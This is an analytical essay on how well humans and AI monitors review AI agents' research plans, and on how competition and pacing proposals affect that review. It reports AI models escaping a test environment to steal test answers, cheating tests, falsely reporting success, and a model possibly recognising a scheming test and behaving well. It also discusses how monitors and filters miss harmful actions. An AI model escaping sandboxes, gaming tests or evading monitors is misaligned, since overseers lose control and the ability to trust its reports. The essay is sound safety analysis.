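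The best experiment on AI and programming skill studied people who were learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. They gave a randomly chosen half access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

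According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the programmers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI debugged better because they had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

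How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
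| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last rows look almost the same from outside because the AI wrote the code in both, but the people in the last row then asked questions about it. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

The study's conflict of interest makes its result more credible, because Tamkin works at Anthropic, Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, and the company sells the kind of tool that did badly. Its main limit is that it tested learning over about an hour, not the loss of skills that people already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes learning new skills ("formation") from the skills people already have ("stock"), and points out that an experienced professional is still forming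 skills when learning an unfamiliar tool. The same applies to a senior researcher who reviews plans in a new subfield. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group without AI scored higher at every level of programming experience, including among people with more than seven years.

For skills that people already have, the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths such as adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight such growths on the screen. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards.

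Sánchez treats this as an early warning, not proof of lost skill. Nobody randomised the procedures, so the patients may have differed or the season may have mattered. The doctors might also have become less careful without losing skill, for example if they expected the AI to be there. Better habits could fix that quickly, while rebuilding a lost skill would take much longer.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors did better with AI. Once they stopped using it, their results were about the same as at the start, after adjustment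 for differences between patients, so they had apparently neither lost skill nor learned from using it.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and the Polish results with a fall of 11% to 47%. A fall of 15% or 20% would fit both. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, while an earlier trial in Sánchez's review found that much of AI's benefit came from very small growths. If doctors had stopped looking carefully for those, the Norwegian study might have missed the change. And AI hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have depended on it.

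Mitchell et al. and Bodkin et al. also cite a study of essay writing by Kosmyna et al. (2025), in which people who relied on a language model remembered less of their essays and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. The study is weak evidence that reviewers lose their skills, because the sample was small and weaker connectivity during one task doesn't show that anyone became worse at thinking.

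### From scans and code to research plans

None of these experiments involved people reviewing research plans. The closest case comes from a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, where scientists at first accepted an agent's analysis that used one fly to represent the whole group. Those scientists were testing agents, and their job included checking the logs for failures. An ordinary reviewer, who wants the result and has no reason to expect a shortcut, would probably have been less likely to find it. But this is one case from fieldwork, so it can't show how often this happens.

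Automation bias seems the most likely to carry over to the review of research plans. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine, where physicians made similar mistakes when they thought the advice came from a person. Research plans may make it worse because they are hard to check. Sánchez hypothesizes that AI helps doctors most when it points to something they can quickly inspect, such as a spot on a scan, and less when it gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, because checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it from scratch. A research plan is clearly more like the diagnosis than the spot.

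Approval fatigue applies to plan review only if plans arrive like permission requests. A team that spends half an hour on each of four plans a day has little in common with a programmer who clicks through 50 requests in a session, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people still engage with plans. The two situations become much more alike when reviewers spend three minutes on each plan, or when an agent splits one plan into dozens of small requests for computing time and data.

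Deskilling is the hardest to predict because it takes so long. The Polish study covered only six months, while researchers spend years learning which experiments go wrong and why. Today's senior reviewers gained that knowledge before agents could run experiments, so they may keep most of it for some time, especially if they still do some research by hand. Their junior colleagues, like Shen and Tamkin's AI group, have an assistant that resolves most errors before they have to understand them. A company could therefore have capable reviewers for several more years without training anyone to replace them.

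## How competition shortens review

Hiring more reviewers costs a company money, and limiting how many plans its agents submit slows its research. Whether it does either depends partly on what its rivals would do in the meantime.

The argument that competition shortens review has four premises:

- Careful review takes time.
- Time spent on review is lead lost to rivals.
- Part of the cost of a missed flaw falls on other people, or arrives much later.
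- No company can verify that its rivals are reviewing carefully.

If all four are true, each company reviews less than it would if it could count on the others, and they all end up with less review than any of them wanted. This can happen even if no company is reckless. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading AI companies.

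### How well the premises hold

Careful review takes time, but the delay hurts a company only if it holds up other work, and it may not if the experiment has to wait for computing capacity anyway. A team can also run a cheap pilot while someone reviews the plan for the expensive version. Review delays are most likely to hurt when every other step has become fast, which is also when cutting review gains the most.

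A day lost to review matters more when rivals are close. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-week delay would use up 6% to 12% of the lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that computing power matters more than those few months. On Parrack's rough figures, one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Such a lab could lose nearly half its working time to review and still keep up with the Chinese lab. It would not have this margin if its closest rival were another American lab with similar resources.

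An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how a flaw at one company can harm another. Two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. The breach also forced OpenAI to pause its own training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, according to Axios.

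Verifying what competitors are doing is difficult even when their projects are large. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A skipped review is even easier to hide because, unlike a secret training run, it doesn't use a great deal of computing power.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the conclusion is inevitable. Four of the people who seem to be giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, and Grace asks what stops them from coordinating. The question is fair, since the heads of AI companies can talk to each other, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, but they would still need a way to verify that everyone was keeping to an agreement.

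### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of this kind of argument. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

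Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team usually can't make up for a difference in capability by cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, the chance of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

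s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 1:

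| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

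Surprisingly, the teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a wide margin can therefore be more careful than one with a rival just behind it.

If s stands for how thoroughly a company reviews its research, the model somewhat strengthens the original argument. In the model, a team that causes a disaster suffers as much as everyone else, yet it still cuts safety. So review suffers even if the companies share the harm, as long as each would rather run a risk itself than see a rival win.

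However, the model describes a single race with one winner and one chance of disaster. Real companies release one model after another, several of them can profit at once, and a missed flaw is more likely to waste a week than to cause a catastrophe. The model also assumes that each added bit of safety slows a company by the same amount, while in practice a quick look at a plan's budget takes little time and catches some serious errors. Nobody knows the real values of µ and e, so the percentages are only useful for comparing one situation with another.

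The result about information complicates the case for AI companies being more open. If a company publishes how capable its unreleased AI system is, a rival may learn that it is close enough to catch up by taking fewer safety precautions. Publishing how carefully the company reviews its research might have the opposite effect, but the theoretical model doesn't cover this, because its teams choose their safety levels without seeing each other's.

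### What would make careful review the better choice

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth 10 and split it evenly if they review their research equally carefully. If only one cuts its review, it gets ahead and takes 8, leaving its rival 2. Cutting review also leads to accidents, which on average cost the company that cut it 1 and its rival 2, for example because customers lose trust in the whole industry. Each cell shows company A's result first.

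| | B reviews carefully | B cuts review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews carefully** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **A cuts review** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by cutting review, and the same is true for B. So both cut it and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each if both had kept it.

If a company's loss from its own accidents rises from 1 to 4, careful review becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. A company that cuts review alone then gets 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 it gets by being careful. If the rival has already cut review, being careful gives 0 and cutting gives −1. The loss has to exceed 3, the extra share of the market that a company gains by cutting review, so making the lead less valuable would also work. Harm to the rival doesn't affect the choice, and neither does harm to the public, which isn't in the table.

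Repetition can also change the choice. Suppose the companies play many rounds, and if one cuts review, the other cuts its own from then on. The company that cuts first gains 2 once and loses 3 in every later round. If there is always more than a 40% chance of another round, both do better by staying careful. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing.

### When review pays for itself

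A seriously flawed research plan is probably already expensive for the company that runs it. It wastes computing power and staff time, and if it produces a false result, the company may build further research on it. Careful review could therefore make a company faster as well as safer. Parrack argues this about whole companies, noting that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might be as fast as rushing, or faster.

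For a single plan, review saves time if

share of plans with a flaw × share of flaws caught × time lost to a missed flaw > time spent on review

In the earlier example, 2% of plans were flawed and the careful reviewer caught 80% of the flawed ones. A half-hour review therefore saves time on average if a missed flaw wastes more than about 31 hours, which is quite likely for a large experiment. A full-day review saves time if a missed flaw wastes more than 62 days, or just over six days if 20% of plans are flawed. (These figures ignore sound plans that the reviewer wrongly refuses.) So a company acting purely in its own interest should still do some review, and more of it for expensive experiments and for agents that make many mistakes.

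The calculation only counts losses that the company itself suffers and can trace to the flaw. Different flaws do very badly or very well by this standard:

| Flaw in the plan | Who pays first | When it is likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| The method works only on small models | The company | When it trains a larger model |
| A test of ability uses questions from the training data | The company | When the model does worse in real use |
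| A test of safety uses questions from the training data | Users and the public | After release, if ever |
| The test environment isn't properly closed off | Outsiders whose systems the agents reach | Within days, if somebody notices |
| The training rewards a model for hiding bad behaviour | Possibly nobody for some time | Perhaps several models later |

The second and third rows describe the same mistake in different kinds of test. In a test of ability, the mistake makes a useless method look good, and the company loses money by relying on it, whereas in a safety test it lets the company release a dangerous model sooner because the model looks safe. Competition therefore gives companies much less reason to look for the mistake in safety tests. The claim that review pays for itself is right about much of ordinary research, but it is weakest for the flaws that safety researchers worry about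 most.

### What companies have written and done

The clearest written evidence that competition changes a company's behaviour is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risks. Early versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Semafor reported. PC Gamer quotes the policy's explanation that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

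Anthropic itself says that rivals were part of the reason it weakened a written promise. The change doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic reviewed anything less carefully. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports and outside review of those reports, so it isn't simply a looser version of the old policy. The policy also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes earlier work that raised concerns about letting companies lower their safeguards because of a competitor's releases.

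Anthropic made a similar case in its June 2026 essay on AI that builds itself. It wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish "much less" than a joint pause because it would change who the front-runner is without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a convenient view for a company that was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) noted at the time. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, doesn't think the essay was a genuine call to slow down. The essay is poor evidence of motives, since a company could have published it whether or not it was sincere, but rivals can still learn from it that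 Anthropic doesn't see stopping alone as a solution.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). He warned that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks of AI more acute. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that a developer that slowed down alone would lose some.

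In November, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace. The race argument predicts this pattern, in which a company wants more caution from everyone than it will accept alone. Anthropic may also have chosen the shorter wait as a starting point, since it calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step" and says it may lengthen the wait.

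Competition evidently leaves a leading company some room to be careful, which the race argument doesn't predict. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for any rival to agree. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

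Time pressure has also affected the people who test finished models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model, has a section called "On evaluation integrity under time pressure". Staff had used the model itself, through Claude Code, to debug the software that was testing it, and the card acknowledges the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation in this way. The time pressure may have had causes other than competition.

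In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for risks, compared with several months for earlier ones. Its sources were people familiar with the testing, and some blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. Both explanations could be true, because automation can shorten a test without making it worse. But some faults only appear after people have worked with a model for a long time.

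### Releases and research plans

Nearly all of this evidence is about releases, training runs and the testing of finished models. None of it measures how long people spend reviewing research plans, or whether they spend less time when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the most relevant example because it limits which models may do research inside the company, but it doesn't require anyone to read what those models propose.

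Competition might put less pressure on plan review than on release testing. Customers and investors are waiting for a launch on a set date, but nobody outside the company knows that a plan exists. If a reviewer spends another day on one experiment out of hundreds, the release date may not move.

The same secrecy could also make plan review easier to cut than release testing. A company that shortens its release tests has to explain itself in a system card, and outside testers may complain to a newspaper, but it can shorten plan reviews without a public explanation. Leading companies could find out which effect is stronger by comparing their review times and refusal rates in the weeks before and after a competitor's major release. They would have to account for changes in the number and difficulty of plans, which might also rise when a company is trying to catch up.

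### Slowing down together

If companies are cutting review to keep up with each other, a joint slowdown could ease that pressure, which better reviewers can't do. The idea has support inside the companies. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). OpenAI also holds that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company.

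Anthropic says a credible pause would require several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Countries have done something similar with arms-control treaties, but they took decades to build the systems for verifying compliance.

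One of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for American law would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share, so a company that secretly used it for capability research would be giving its discoveries to its competitors.

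Another proposal would make companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Nine months is about twenty times as long as the wait Anthropic adopted. The rule would delay the point at which an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. It would also slow progress most if each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when a slowdown matters most.

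A cap on computing power should reduce the number of experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a later version of this idea, in which an example company lowers the share of its computing power that goes to capability research from 64% to 19%. If the number of plans fell in proportion, the five reviewers who faced 60 plans a day would face about 18, just within their capacity of 20. The company would also have a reason to choose experiments carefully, like the biologist who had room for only three of thirty. But agents could respond by proposing many smaller experiments, which would leave the reviewers no better off.

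A delay rule would give reviewers nine months to learn what kinds of mistakes a model makes, but it wouldn't directly reduce the number of plans, since a nine-month-old model can still write plenty. Neither rule requires a company to review anything, so a company that values speed could run its remaining experiments without reading the plans.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run option would reward review more directly. The government would cap the risk that each company may create, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and outside assessors would estimate each company's risk. A company with a better review process could then earn permission to move faster. The difficulty is that companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

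All of these rules depend on knowing what companies do with their computers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a delay rule needs verified reports of computing use, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored machines. The reports would classify every computing job a company runs, for example as serving customers or capability research, and an independent auditor would check them. In the longer web version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all computing power, a company capped at 15% might be using 21%.

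*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main version of Gan's economic model, taking it from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research, though the numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works. Taking the computing power from customers would leave reviewers with as many capability experiments to review as before.

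### Falling behind, and other objections

Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow China too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, and says those companies could speed up again if China got close. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

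These replies suggest that the United States could slow down briefly without losing its lead, but they rest on estimates that could be wrong. Its advantage in computing power might shrink if export controls fail, and the government might notice too late that the lead was gone. An American rule would still help a good deal with the narrower problem of review. Leading American companies compete with one another for customers, and a rule that binds them all would remove much of the advantage any of them gains by rushing.

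Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent the companies from coordinating a pause. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. There is a good reason for these restrictions, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and that the industry shouldn't be left to regulate itself.

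In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also relies on a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts better staff and its competitors copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers running both the race to the top and the race for the lead a bad trade-off if even the "top" is not safe enough. Job candidates also can't reward careful plan review, because they can't see it.

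Other critics think the current proposals are much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that reaching the level of AI capability he fears might take six more generations of Claude. Fourteen days for each would add 84 days. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities) by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough either, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

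## Handing review to other AI systems

A joint slowdown would give reviewers less to read, but a company can act without one by having AI systems do the reading. Anthropic already does much of its checking this way.

Employees at Anthropic could no longer read everything their agents produced. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Employees have turned instead to what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring the agents and building tools that make the agents' work easier to see.

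### Reading only what the monitor flags

In supervision by exception, people review only the work that an automatic system flags. Claude Code's automatic check is a small-scale example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that classifiers, AI models that sort actions into categories, handle some of the approvals that users used to give.

A person who reads the work itself can notice a fault that nobody thought to look for, as the fruit-fly biologists did. Under supervision by exception, a flawed plan has to pass through two stages before anyone stops it:

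share of flawed plans stopped = share that the filter flags × share of those that the person recognises

The five reviewers who receive 60 plans a day and have time to read 20 recognise 80% of the flawed plans they read. When they chose the 20 at random, they stopped about 27% of all the flawed plans. If an AI filter chooses the 20 and includes three quarters of the flawed plans, they stop 60%. The filter beats a random choice whenever it selects more than a third of the flawed plans, so even a mediocre one helps an overloaded team. It does harm only if it rates flawed plans as safer than sound ones, which could happen if the agents that write the most polished text also make the mistakes that are hardest to spot.

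However, nobody reads the other 40 plans. If the filter misses a whole type of flaw, the reviewers never see an example and may conclude that agents don't make that mistake. The team could guard against this by using two of its 20 daily reviews on unflagged plans chosen at random, or about 500 plans a year. If 2% of all plans are flawed and the filter misses a quarter of those, the 500 would contain about four flawed plans, and the reviewers would recognise three. This would prove that the filter misses flaws, but the team would need much longer to work out how many.

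### Full coverage and unknown misses

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents, along with its index of how much research Claude leads. Park's summary for Korean developers, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the figures for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Monitors checked every agent action and blocked 0.002% of them, or one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

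One person could spend half an hour on each of the 50 cases and still have more than a third of the working week left, so reviewers needn't suffer the fatigue of clicking through hundreds of requests. How much they can catch therefore depends mostly on whether they are sent the right 50.

The 100% figure doesn't help with that. It means that every action passes a monitor, much as a building can have a smoke detector in every room whether or not the detectors work. The share of blocked actions doesn't help either, because very different situations produce the same number. Here are three invented ones, each with a million actions:

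| Harmful actions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Total blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.002% | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 0.002% | 180 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.002% | 100 |

The monitor is perfect in the first row and useless in the third. To tell which case applies, somebody has to test the monitor on actions known to be harmful and count how many it blocks. Park says an outside check of these figures would need a published detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts by outsiders to get past the monitors.

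Anthropic has published a test like this for Claude Code's automatic check, which blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands. If the internal monitors did equally well and never blocked a harmless action, only two or three harmful actions in a million would get through. But the test covered a different system, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous. Outsiders can't yet provide the missing evidence. METR had unusually close access when it studied a related question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the report's most informative evidence.

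Research can also be bad without involving any harmful action. A plan whose test questions also appear in the training data can run from start to finish without any action that a security monitor should block. Even if the monitor blocked very few actions and every block was right, many of the experiments could still be unsound.

Automatic checking has a clearer advantage when people want to search old records for something specific. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company searched 481 million records and found four cybersecurity tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all, and people who each read a few thousand would probably never have found the common cause. But the search happened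 after the events, and four is a minimum, since any search can overlook cases that don't match what it looks for.

### What staff say about the change

Employees' own accounts suggest that some have moved quite far from the details of their work. In its June essay, Anthropic published several unsigned comments from internal discussions. One employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A supervisor most needs to understand the work when things break. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI has similarly said that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

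These are individual statements, and the company chose which of its employees' comments to publish. People whose jobs have changed the most probably write the most about the change. Someone who has stopped writing code may still read it closely, and an engineer could have had confusing days long before AI agents were in use.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), an older but more systematic source, draws on a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 people, both conducted in August 2025. Some staff worried about losing the skills they need to criticise the code that Claude writes. The study did not measure any loss of skill, but the staff used the tools every day, and some were already worried when Claude led almost none of the company's research.

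Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation skills, and that junior positions now make up a smaller share of technical hiring. These changes make sense if agents do the implementing, but they could make it harder to train the next generation of reviewers.

### What an AI reviewer can add

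An AI reviewer can read every change to a codebase, including the dull ones, at any hour. The best evidence from inside a company that this finds real faults comes from Anthropic, which examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service. It found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

All of these bugs had already got past the company's engineers and its other checks, so an AI reviewer that could find only what people find would have scored close to zero. A third is therefore a good result, and it shows that Claude and the engineers missed at least partly different bugs. It doesn't mean that Claude catches a third of all bugs, since the easier ones never caused an incident and so weren't in the test.

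Anthropic gives no count of false alarms for the test, and a reviewer that flagged everything would catch every bug. In the study by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor with access to logs and code flagged 30% of the sound projects. Engineers who receive that many false alarms would soon learn to ignore them.

The other weakness is that the result, as Anthropic describes it, comes from code its engineers wrote, in which Claude caught mistakes they had missed. Claude now writes more than 80% of the company's merged code, so the automated reviewer mostly checks code written by a closely related model, or possibly by the same one. The retrospective can't show whether the reviewer would also catch a third of the bugs in that code.

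There is some reason to doubt that AI reviewers would be critical enough. In the study by Liu and colleagues, they favoured AI-written research plans, while human reviewers did not. The AI reviewers may have preferred a certain style without missing any flaws. Still, the result is a concern because a company would want its reviewer to be more critical of a plan than the plan's author is.

### Four ways for errors to escape

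*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest argument that AI research will contain errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which agents do most of the research on making AI safe, and people then combine the results to estimate how likely it is that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but think the estimate could still be badly wrong, for four reasons.

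Training agents on human approval creates optimisation pressure. If reviewers always ask about missing comparisons but rarely check how an agent divides its data, the agent will learn to include the comparisons. It will keep making mistakes in dividing the data, because those rarely lose it approval. Its plans may then contain fewer errors, but the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. A reviewer who judges the agent by how often they find errors will think it has improved more than it has.

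Agents can also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test may see the name and behave well. Renaming the file takes a few seconds, but a reviewer who has only checked people's work might not think to look at file names.

Some arguments may be impossible for people to evaluate. An agent might use a pattern it learned from enormous amounts of data to conclude that a new model is safe, and explain the conclusion with concepts that have no human equivalent. A reviewer could not tell whether the argument contained an error. This is a prediction about much more capable systems, whereas the other three problems can affect research by current agents.

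The last reason is that copies of one model share their training and internal parameters, so their mistakes tend to coincide. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, and that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Suppose each paper would have a 20% chance of reaching its reassuring conclusion even if the model were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of all ten doing so is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all go wrong together when the shared theory is wrong, the chance is still 20%. Somebody who read all ten carefully, found no mistake in any of them and treated them as independent could be overconfident by a factor of about two million.

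Bowkis and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and the current failures they cite are mostly crude. For example, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The developers measured these failures, so they could detect them. The idea that subtler errors make up a growing share of what gets through remains a conjecture.

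Human science has also always contained errors that whole fields missed. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity persuaded them otherwise. Researchers can correct most errors in AI research in the same way. If a training method doesn't work, a later model will perform badly and somebody will investigate. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but point out that an overoptimistic safety assessment may lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

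### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI reviewer can catch flaws that the first one misses, but how much it helps depends on how independent their misses are. If each reviewer misses 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of flaws.

Now suppose that 5% of flaws belong to a type that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because they are copies of the same model. Each still misses 10% overall, so each must miss about 5.3% of the visible flaws (the other 5 percentage points, spread over 95% of the flaws). The share that both miss is then

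0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The second reviewer has cut the misses roughly in half, when a company that assumed independence would expect a tenfold cut. Further copies do almost nothing:

| Number of reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, with a shared 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

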